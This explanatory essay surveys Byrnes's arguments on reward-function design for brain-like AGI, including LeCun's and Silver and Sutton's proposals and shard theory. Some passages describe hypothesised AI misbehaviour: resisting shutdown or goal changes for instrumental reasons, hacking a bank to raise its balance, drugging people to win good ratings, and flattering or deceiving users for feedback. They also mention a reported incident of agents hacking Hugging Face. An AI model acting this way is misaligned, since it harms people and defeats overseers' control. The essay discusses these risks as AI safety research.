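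Later research on S.M. suggests that a social drive can matter for a specific ability. She was very bad at recognising fear in photographs of faces. In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she didn't look at people's eyes unprompted. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. Her brain could still interpret the information, but she rarely got it because she lacked the usual tendency to look for it. The instruction replaced that drive, at least for as long as she followed it.

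### The case from cultural learning

Researchers who study cultural learning see social motives as central to human ability. They think people are capable mainly because each generation learns from the last, which requires children who want to watch, copy and cooperate.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68% of the problems about space, quantity and causes. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. If humans' only advantage were a better general learning algorithm, one might expect the children to do better on both kinds of problem. But the children had already lived with people for more than two years, so the tests can't separate innate motives from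 what the children had learned.

Children also copy more than they need to. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent and showed that these steps did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. Copying every step helps when nobody knows why a method works. The explorers Burke and Wills starved in Australia in 1861 while eating nardoo, a plant that local Aboriginal people ate safely. They had not copied the full method of preparing it, and raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1.

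This evidence conflicts less with Byrnes's argument than it first seems. A society may need cooperative people to build up knowledge and pass it on, even if one person with little compassion can learn it from the others. Cultural learning depends most directly on attention to people and a willingness to copy them, and someone can have both without being kind. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who thinks people learn even imitation from their culture, still includes social motivation and a bias towards faces and voices in what she calls the genetic "starter kit".

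### Do children absorb their values from culture?

A reader of Byrnes's work used Heyes's ideas to question Byrnes's view of values. Children might become kind and honest the way they pick up grammar, by growing up among people who treat kindness and honesty as normal. If so, these values would not depend on reward, and an AI might absorb them too.

Culture affects what children come to value. In 2013, Bailey House and colleagues compared children's sharing choices in six societies, from Los Angeles to forager communities. When sharing was costly, young children behaved much alike across societies. During middle childhood they diverged, as each group moved towards the behaviour of the adults around it. Innate drives that are much the same everywhere can't explain that divergence by themselves.

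Byrnes replies that everyone in every culture knows how to be mean or dishonest, so whether people are kind depends on what they want. He also thinks children imitate because they want to. Someone may copy another person to get an apple from the cupboard, or take up skateboarding because the people they admire do it. In the skateboarding case, social drives have turned other people's interest into a new desire, so culture supplies the content of the value and a drive explains why the child adopts it.

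The reader accepted most of this but suggested that early imitation might also change the drives. That remains possible, since some circuits in the Steering Subsystem change with experience.

Sociopaths are better evidence about values than about ability. They grow up in the same cultures as everyone else and learn the rules well enough to explain them, but this doesn't make them care about the rules. Byrnes cites an attempt to teach empathy to psychopaths that mainly made them better at faking it. The attempt involved adults and is closer to an anecdote than a trial, so it can't rule out that different treatment in early childhood would have an effect. It does show that a learner can know a value in detail without adopting it.

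### Ability, values or both

The evidence ties different drives to different results, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

| Drive | Effect on ability | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and interest in the effects of one's actions | Large in machines when rewards are rare; likely in infants | Little direct evidence |
| Attention to faces and speech | Likely, but nobody has measured its size | Indirect, by exposing the child to people |
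| Wanting to copy, please and cooperate with others | Probably large, because it gives access to what others know | Probably large, because children adopt the values of people they admire |
| Compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness | Not necessary for an individual who can learn from others | The clearest link, since people with little compassion can know moral rules without caring about them |

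The drives in the third row matter most for whether a learner acquires good values along with ability. A child who copies people out of affection learns their skills and tends to adopt their concerns. A learner that copies people only because it is useful can acquire the same skills without the concerns, and a test of ability would not distinguish the two learners.

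## Who would specify the innate part of a brain-like AGI?

Natural selection produced human drives, but someone would have to write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, and a small error in it could have a large effect. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes points out that if a programmer swapped the signs, the same algorithm would get better and better at losing, eventually reaching a superhuman level in Reversi.

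### What developers would include by default

Byrnes sorts the drives an AGI might have into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would developers include them by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that any general intelligence needs | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust, awe | Yes | No |
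| Drives new to the world | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

A developer who leaves out curiosity will notice, because the system won't learn much. Byrnes thinks this omission may be easy to fix. For example, a drive to attend to speech needs only a program that can tell speech from other sounds fairly reliably, and such programs already exist. He thinks a competent researcher might find a sufficient set of drives in a couple of attempts, but that it could also turn out to be very hard.

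Developers would get no such warning if they left out compassion. If a person can be highly intelligent with very little compassion, an AGI without it could pass every test of ability. Byrnes says that before an AGI had human social drives, someone would have to work out exactly how the drives operate, and someone would have to convince developers to include them.

Drives such as raising a bank balance appeal to developers because they correspond directly to what developers want. Byrnes bets that almost any machine-learning researcher who had to build a money-making AI with reinforcement learning would put the bank balance in the reward function. He expects this to work until the AI becomes competent enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website. By then the system might also resist human control, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched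 off. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

Byrnes's prediction that developers will omit compassion combines a claim about their priorities with a claim about their knowledge. The claim about priorities is open to doubt, because companies have commercial reasons to want AI that treats customers well, and at least one prominent design for a brain-like system includes empathy. The claim about knowledge is harder to dismiss. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would be new to the world and very attractive to developers, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one. He also expects that some new drives would be very good for safety, if researchers could find them.

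### Five possible authors

Several groups could write the specification. They would need different things, and each would leave some decisions to someone else.

| Author | What they need | Main cost | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing rules by hand | A definition of each drive that a program can compute | Mistakes in the definitions become part of the system | How to weigh one drive against another |
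| Users, with measurements of the environment | Signals such as heart rate or sales, and regular feedback | Users may ask for harmful things or misjudge the results | Whose feedback counts when people disagree |
| Artificial evolution or meta-learning | Many simulated lifetimes and a way to score them | A great deal of computation, and results that may be hard to interpret | What the score should measure |
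| Neuroscientists copying human drives | An account of the relevant brain circuits | Years of research that may not succeed | Which drives to copy, and how strong to make them |
| People who rate behaviour or write principles | Raters, or a model that understands the principles | Errors in unfamiliar situations | Who writes the principles and who checks how the model applies them |

A real system would probably combine several of these. Engineers might write a curiosity bonus by hand, for example, and use human ratings for manners.

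### LeCun's intrinsic cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with hand-written drives. The agent proposes a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the situations that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted situation a number called its energy, which measures how uncomfortable the agent would be. The agent revises its plan to lower the total energy, takes the first action or first few actions, and plans again.

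The energy of a situation s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which works like a reward function with the sign reversed. TC comes from a critic, a part of the system that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

LeCun suggests that a robot's drives could include avoiding damage, keeping its battery charged and seeking new situations. The robot could also enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are happy and find their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds penalties for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. LeCun prefers giving an agent objectives to programming each behaviour directly, because the agent can then adapt when conditions change.

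He also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can corrupt it. The drives are fixed, but another module, the configurator, changes their weights to suit the task. Suppose a care robot can move a patient slowly, at a battery cost of 4 and no pain, or quickly, at a battery cost of 1 and a pain cost of 2. If pain has twice the weight of battery use, the slow method's total cost is 4 and the fast method's is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so the robot moves slowly. If the configurator weights them equally, the fast method's total falls to 3, so the robot moves quickly. Engineers would therefore also have to decide how far the configurator may lower each drive's weight.

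Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of this architecture but argues that the proposed drives would not make the system safe and that some would work against human control. A robot that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission, and a curious one has a reason to stop people from keeping it somewhere dull. Byrnes argues that treating the robot well wouldn't solve the problem, because sociopaths don't reliably return kindness.

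The drives meant to produce kindness have a different weakness. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module. An AI could get an almost perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

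Byrnes doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily choose this plan, only that nobody has a strong reason to expect good behaviour in situations unlike the rated videos, and that a capable AI could create many such situations. This criticism is persuasive against a simple rating network but less conclusive against LeCun's plan as a whole, since LeCun never committed to that network.

One reader suggested improving the approach by first training a model on video of people, then teaching it to rate their feelings. Byrnes replied that any competent engineer would do something like this anyway, and that the hard problem would remain. Another reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost module would receive the world model's representations rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that these representations would keep changing as the system learned, while the module had to stay the same.

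A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the architecture. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post also suggested that the higher levels of the world model should change very little over any five-year period, so that people could keep up with how the AI thinks. That might make the system easier to supervise, but the AI would lose much of the fast learning that makes a brain-like design attractive.

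### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, which promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan actions subject to safety guardrails. The company describes what the guardrails will do but not who will write them. In an earlier talk, excerpted in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun made the same promise and contrasted safety by design with the fine-tuning used to control language models' behavior.

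LeCun came closest to answering Byrnes in February 2026, when he rejected Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that advanced AI should make predictions rather than pursue goals. In a statement reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wants AI that can do nothing except pursue the goals people give it, and that is built so that it cannot violate its guardrails.

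This doesn't answer Byrnes's question. Even a system that always obeyed its cost function would be only as safe as that function, and LeCun has not specified one that would make an AGI care about people. The plan is more convincing for the products AMI Labs says it will develop, which include industrial control and robotics. An engineer can set a maximum force for a robot arm and test whether the arm stays within it, but nobody has a comparable definition of human welfare.

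LeCun isn't worried about this. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. Better sandboxes would help, but his explanation also implies a mistake in the specification, because whoever set the agents' objective had failed to rule out hacking.

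### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would let users adjust the reward function as the system runs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI can't go far beyond human knowledge if it learns mainly from human data. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

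Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits, energy use or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked an agent for help getting fitter, its rewards might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. A neural network would combine these measurements into one reward, and the user's feedback would gradually change the network. The overall goal would be to satisfy the user, and the measurements would provide more frequent guidance.

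Silver and Sutton think this flexibility would make AI safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Under their proposal, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to how people set and revise goals for one another, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

In an April 2025 reply, Byrnes agreed that powerful agents of this kind might be built, but denied that Silver and Sutton had a workable plan for making them care about people. His objections to LeCun's proposal apply here too. An agent that wants good feedback can get it by being useful, but also by flattering or deceiving the user. Once the agent has goals, it also has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, so user feedback may correct a weak system but not one strong enough to resist.

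LeCun wants the drives to be immutable, while Silver and Sutton want them to adapt. LeCun's approach makes any error in the original specification permanent. An adaptable reward can go wrong even if the original specification is right, because the agent could influence the people who adjust it. The choice depends partly on whether engineers are more likely to make a serious mistake at the start or to lose control of later revisions.

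Both men now have their own companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* says that Silver hopes to build "superlearners". His investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that a superlearner would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

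Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) describes the lab's goal in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his cofounder want agents to keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us".

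These plans make the reward function more important. A model trained on human writing starts with some idea of how decent people behave. A superlearner that started without human data would have to learn this from its environment, and only its rewards could give it a reason to behave decently.

### Letting evolution or another algorithm find the reward

Engineers could also copy the process that produced human drives. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which someone judges its whole life. They defined the best reward function as

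r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r over its lifetime, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The search tries many reward functions and keeps the one whose agents have the highest average fitness.

In one experiment, simulated agents lived on a grid with two boxes, and a search selected reward functions by the agents' fitness, which depended only on how much food they ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of an agent's life. The best reward functions still rewarded opening boxes, because agents that had practised were ready when food appeared. This is a simple example of how selection can produce something like a drive to explore or play.

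Singh and colleagues still had to choose the fitness function, F, so the search only moved the problem of specification from the reward function to F. A suitable F for "eats a lot of food" is easy to write, but one for "is good for people" would run into the same difficulties as a hand-written reward. Success on F also wouldn't guarantee that the agent wanted what F measured. For example, natural selection favoured having descendants, but people use contraception.

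Evolving compassion in a simulation would be especially difficult. Human social drives presumably evolved because our ancestors depended on one another over many generations. A simulation might need many agents that depend on one another in a similar way, and those agents might evolve to care about each other without caring about humans.

More recent work has automated a different part of the design, the learning rule. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a rule for reinforcement learning by comparing how well populations of agents learned in many environments. On a standard set of Atari games, the rule outperformed those that people had designed. According to Kahn, Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Silver's company. The games still supplied the rewards, however. If this approach keeps improving, engineers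 may be able to get powerful learning algorithms without understanding them, but they will still have to decide what those algorithms should pursue.

### Copying human social drives

Byrnes would prefer to find out how human social drives work and use that as a starting point for an AGI's reward function. The main attraction is that the human reward function is known to produce compassion sometimes. He has a tentative account of the brain circuits involved, but says it needs much more evidence, particularly from maps of how neurons connect.

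In December 2025 he called for a new field of "reward function design" that would bring together neuroscience and AI. He estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI focus on how the brain learns from rewards and pay little attention to the circuits that supply them.

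He thinks this work should come before the rest of the AGI is ready. He imagines a proposal to bioengineer an intelligent new species, with only a few vague phrases about the species' attitude to humans. Most people would want that attitude worked out before anyone created the species. The work on AGI might take a long time or turn out to have no solution, and a finished recipe for a capable but callous AGI could spread in the meantime.

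This is a good argument for funding the research early, but a weaker argument that copying human drives would work. People with ordinary social drives are also jealous, status-seeking and sometimes cruel, and they behave differently when they have great power over others. Engineers could leave out some drives or strengthen others, but the result would be a new design without the human track record that made copying attractive. They would also have to decide whose level of compassion to use, since people vary widely.

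### Ratings, demonstrations and written principles

Companies already use human judgement to shape language models. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 comparisons were enough. From these, a program learned a reward function r, under which the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

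P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for instance, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. No one had to define a backflip in code. The same procedure can teach a language model to be polite.

Written principles reduce the number of human ratings needed. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers using a list of principles, and its choices train the reward function. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasoning behind its guidance. Written principles make the specification easier for outsiders to read, but the specification also includes the model's interpretation of the text, which nobody can read directly.

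A brain-like AGI that began from scratch wouldn't understand a constitution at first. Engineers could have a separate language model do the judging and use its verdicts as rewards. That would be much more sophisticated than Byrnes's network of video ratings, because a language model could recognise that drugging people into gratitude is wrong. But it would still have to judge situations unlike its training examples, and the AGI would have a reason to look for cases where the judge was mistaken.

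Another method is to infer a reward function from what people do, assuming that their actions reveal what they want. LeCun lists this as one way to specify an agent's behaviour. Byrnes doubts that it would suit a brain-like AGI, because the system would first have to identify which parts of its own world model correspond to a person and that person's values. He also isn't convinced that an AI that learns and adopts someone's current desires would be safe once it became far more capable than people.

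### Could a cortex do without drives?

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the cortex, offers a way to avoid the problem. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the cortex builds a model of the world and that a model, like a map, has no goals. He attributes dangerous human desires to older parts of the brain. If engineers copy the cortex and leave out those desires, he sees little reason to fear that the resulting AI will turn against people.

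Byrnes shares much of Hawkins's picture of the brain but thinks Hawkins's argument misses the important question. A map doesn't do anything until someone uses it, and companies want systems that act, so something has to play the role of the Steering Subsystem. Safety depends on what that part rewards. LeCun similarly claims that useful systems need objectives.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the cortex and urges us to overcome our older drives and aim for a better future. But if the cortex has no goals, it couldn't want a better future. Byrnes concludes that noble desires also originate in the Steering Subsystem.

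A reader of Byrnes's work offered a better defence of Hawkins, suggesting that engineers should build something close to a cortex alone and direct it in ways unlike any biological brain, such as with written prompts. Early language models were a rough example, since they learned to predict text and people told them what to do. This approach is promising when someone needs only a prediction. But developers have found it valuable to train such models further with rewards, so someone still has to decide what to reward.

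### What else shapes an AI's goals

The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that "everything depends on the AI's reward function", and that a well-designed one would ensure benevolence. Byrnes agrees that the reward function matters a lot but thinks Shanahan confuses what a system is rewarded for with the goals it develops. Two agents with the same reward function can develop different goals if they have different experiences.

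People's values also depend on how they grow up, as the differences between children in different societies show. Byrnes concedes that a kind human may need to have grown up "with a human body, in a human community, at human speed". Nobody could easily provide that for an AI. If it is necessary, even a perfect copy of human social drives would not produce a kind AI in a data centre. Whoever specified the innate part of an AGI would then also have to specify its childhood, and the teachers and companions it learned from would help determine its values.

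Pretraining on human text may be the most important influence on present systems. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are agents built on language models, which learn to imitate people before they receive any rewards. A reader asked Byrnes whether the helpfulness of these models showed that developers already know how to produce good motives. He replied that their helpfulness was irrelevant, because brain-like AGI would learn very differently.

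That reply is reasonable for a system like Silver's superlearner, which would have no human examples to imitate. It is less convincing for the many designs in between, such as a reinforcement learner that starts from a pretrained model. In those systems, imitation could supply much of what a reward function leaves out, at least until further training overrides it. LeCun, by contrast, considers language models unsafe because they imitate people and have no objectives of their own.

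Byrnes expects the field to return to reinforcement learning agents, partly because of the limits of language models. In December 2025 he wrote that people can found and run companies and language models can't, but progress since then has dated that judgement. LeCun made a narrower case in October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he said that AI can already prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Even if language models overcome that limit too, their developers will still have to decide what to reward, because these models are also trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

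### Who would approve the specification?

By default, the engineers who train a system decide what its reward function contains, and their managers decide whether to release it. Outsiders usually get involved after something has gone wrong. Forlini reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". That assigns blame but doesn't give anyone the job of checking the next system's objectives in advance.

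The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes a little further. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes what the model "is designed to optimise for", and regulators can ask to see it. This could help an official notice an AI whose main reward was profit, but the rule doesn't require companies to get the objective approved.

Members of the public can help write a specification too. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the company trained a model on it. The experiment showed that it is practical to involve the public in writing principles. Anthropic still chose the participants' task, turned their answers into training data and decided what to do with the model.

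An outsider's ability to check the specification depends on who wrote it. A regulator could read a constitution or a short hand-written reward function. A neural-network reward function, whether it came from human ratings or an evolutionary search, might contain millions of numbers, so an inspector would have to judge it mainly by testing the system. Drives copied from humans would fall in between, depending on how well neuroscientists understood them.

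The timing of approval would also differ. If LeCun's intrinsic cost really were immutable, a reviewer would have to find any serious mistake before release. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, each user's agent could have a different reward function that changed from week to week. A committee couldn't review them all, so it would have to approve limits on what users could ask for and how far their feedback could change the reward. Someone would also have to decide who could change those limits later.

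Approval would be harder still if the people involved disagreed about the aim. LeCun wants AI that remains under human direction. Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. A reviewer who shared Sutton's view might accept a reward function that LeCun would reject, even if the two agreed on what it would make the system do.

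## How can a fixed reward circuit refer to concepts that are learned later?

Even if everyone agreed that an AGI should care about human welfare, engineers would still have to write a rule that gives a reward when people are better off. A rule about battery charge is easy to write because engineers know which sensor measures the charge, but no sensor measures welfare. A system that learns from scratch may eventually form a concept of welfare, but nobody knows before training which connections will hold that concept.

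The same difficulty arises in the brain. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genes that build the reward circuits can't specify which neurons will come to represent a friend, an insult or a debt. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he compares what the cortex learns to a vast list of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The news that somebody finds you attractive is one state of that list, and that state has to produce the right feeling. Genes can't solve this just by specifying which region handles speech, because the same news about a different admirer arrives as the same kind of data but may produce a very different feeling.

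### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

The simplest solution is to do without learned concepts. The mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape, which Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister demonstrated in 2013, works this way. Nerve fibres from the eye reach the midbrain at a predictable place, so genes can build a crude detector there. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent approaching birds, but genes can't connect an escape circuit to that representation because where it will form isn't predictable.

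Byrnes concludes that the Steering Subsystem generally needs its own sensory processing. Taste signals, for example, go to a small nucleus in the brainstem as well as to the cortex. Byrnes says he would build the same duplication into an AGI, though some writers see it as clumsy design.

Innate detectors make mistakes. A human spider detector probably responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so a centipede may set it off and an odd-looking, motionless spider may not. It also responds only to what is in view, so it can't explain why people get nervous when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them.

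### From the taste of cake to wanting cake

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the brain pairs each innate detector with a learned predictor. The predictor receives signals from a broad area of learned concepts. The detector's output indicates what actually happened, and the predictor adjusts its connections until its own output matches the detector's next output. Genes have to specify where the predictor gets its input and which detector trains it, but not what any of the inputs mean.

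Taste receptors on the tongue connect to a fixed place in the brainstem, so genes can make sweetness rewarding to a hungry child who has never seen a cake. Meanwhile, the child's cortex learns that icing, sponge and the word "cake" go together, and some group of neurons comes to represent cake.

When the child takes a first bite, those neurons are active and the detector reports sweetness. The predictor expected nothing, so it strengthens its connection from the cake neurons. A simple version of the learning rule is

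change in w = α × (S − P)

where w is the strength of that connection, S is the detector's report, P is the predictor's output and α is the learning rate. Suppose that S is 1 for a sweet taste, that α is 0.5 and that P equals w whenever the child thinks of cake. Starting from 0, w rises to 0.5 after one bite, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The neurons for "plate" are active too, but plates often hold food that isn't sweet, which weakens their connection again.

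After a few bites, the predictor responds to the sight of cake before the child tastes anything. The Steering Subsystem can act on this output as if the sweetness had already arrived, and the child's mouth waters. Later, the child thinks of going to the kitchen, where there is some cake left. This thought activates the cake neurons, so the predictor responds, the idea feels good, and the child goes. An innate preference for sweetness has produced a desire for cake, although no gene refers to cake.

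Imagining cake doesn't produce a sweet taste, so S is 0 during a daydream. If the predictor kept learning during daydreams, five of them would reduce w from 0.875 to about 0.03. Byrnes suggests that the brain sets the learning rate to roughly zero when attention is not on the senses, so the predictor still influences the child but doesn't change.

Byrnes also thinks the predictor must affect the reward itself, not only the learner's expectations of reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) uses the spider example to explain why. If only a visible spider produced a negative reward, a person could stop the punishment by closing their eyes, and would learn that an unseen spider is fine. If the predictor can also trigger the punishment, believing that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant. Byrnes calls this effect generalisation upstream of the reward. It also lets people get a reward from thought alone,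 as when someone realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

### Feelings about other people

Other people's feelings are harder for a fixed reward circuit to refer to, because no taste bud or pain fibre detects them. Byrnes worked on this problem for years before he had a proposal he liked.

Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and human movement can each switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when someone thinks about a friend who isn't there.

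The next step involves attention. If a spider runs across the floor while someone is daydreaming about a concert, the brainstem turns their eyes and thoughts to the spider. Without this shift, a predictor might learn to associate fear with the concert. Byrnes proposes that another person's face draws attention in a similar way, and also draws it away from one's own body for a fraction of a second.

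The cortex has learned to represent the state of its owner's body, including pain, tension and pleasure, and a predictor has learned which of those representations go with real pain or pleasure. During that gap, any feeling that the cortex represents is likely to come from its model of the other person. The predictor's output therefore reflects how the other person seems to feel, although it learned only from its owner's feelings.

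Suppose your boss, Zoe, is a bully. One predictor learns from sights and sounds that Zoe's arrival is stressful for you. Another, which learned from your own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe herself looks stressed. The Steering Subsystem can therefore get separate information about your feelings and hers, but not about everything in her mind. If you imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, your brainstem can't use that thought, because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

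Byrnes then proposes a "compassion / spite circuit". Roughly,

reward = F × A × D

where D is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and A measures how important the encounter feels, based on the observer's own arousal. A friend's pain gives a negative reward, so people want to relieve it. An enemy's pain gives a positive one. Someone may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's mood, because A is higher.

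The same circuit could make people want to be liked. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who has just looked you in the eye is usually thinking about you. Many of the feelings you respond to are therefore about you. In 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
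| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

### Which steps have experimental support?

The early steps rest on much better evidence than the later ones.

| Step | Evidence | Byrnes's own confidence in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors trigger reactions | Strong in animals, as with looming shapes in mice and face-like patterns in chicks | "Rock-solid" |
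| Predictors learn what comes before a reward or threat | Strong for simple cues such as lights and sounds | "Rock-solid" |
| Attention controls what the predictors learn | Indirect | Fairly high |
| A predictor of one's own feelings reads other people's | No direct test of the mechanism | Fairly high |
| A circuit turns those readings into compassion or spite | Nobody has located the circuit | Speculative |
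| The same circuit makes people want approval | Mostly everyday experience | Speculative |

The evidence for learned prediction goes back to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at signals that food was coming. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to unexpected juice but, after training, responded instead to the cue before it. These experiments don't show that predictors can use something as abstract as a belief about a friend, but a person who panics at bad news on the phone must have some mechanism that can.

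Rats provide some evidence about compassion. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed trapped rats of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised with a different strain helped that strain and not their own. This fits the idea that experience determines who counts as a friend. But Byrnes acknowledges that rats could do this without reading each other's feelings, for example if they found the sound of a contented rat rewarding.

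Researchers could test the proposal by finding an innate face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each target as a candidate for the "thinking of a person" signal. The theory also suggests that people with low arousal should care more about status relative to compassion, since only strong signals such as eye contact would activate their circuit. Byrnes hasn't checked this, and thinks other factors could hide the effect. A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that approval can explain why people keep enforcing a norm that others already enforce, but not why anyone started to. Byrnes agreed that the first step needs another cause. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a revised version of the neuroscience proposal, still describes the proposal as a sketch.

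### Shard theory

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, starts from the same problem and reaches a different conclusion. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. They could reward it for the number of trees in its world model, but before training they can't tell how it will represent a tree. Turner argues that genes can't detect thoughts of death for the same reason, so they can't directly make people fear it. He says they also can't directly detect when someone is thinking about family, considering an affair or looking at a person of higher status.

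Turner argues that genes have no direct access to most of the interesting things people think about, so values must come from simpler circuits and learning. He also considers two other possibilities, that evolution solved the problem in a way engineers can copy, or in a way they can't. He first put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

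He also considers whether learning might reliably put a concept in the same place in everyone's brain, so that genes could connect a circuit to it. He objects that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people still care about others. This is evidence against a circuit wired to one exact location for the concept of a person, but much weaker evidence against a predictor, which can take input from a whole region and learn which signals matter. Face patches form in about the same places in each monkey, so a rough location may often be enough.

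A later reviewer of Turner's essay made the related objection that the cortex's concepts may be connected to fear and pleasure from the start. Thinking about a dangerous man with a weapon, for instance, makes the heart race. The reviewer reasoned that older brain circuits regulated the body before the cortex became large, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

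Quintin Pope and Turner built a theory of values on this argument. They call a value a "shard", meaning a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In their example, a baby likes the taste of juice. Reward strengthens whatever led to the juice, so the baby learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around looking for one, and later to work out where one might be. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a general influence in favour of friendship.

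On this theory, simple rewards and ordinary learning may be enough to produce human values, without a large set of detailed innate drives. The learning part has some experimental support. According to USC Dornsife, researchers found that people came to care more about someone whose happiness they had learned to associate with rewards for themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But the participants already had normal social drives, so the experiment can't show whether concern would develop without them.

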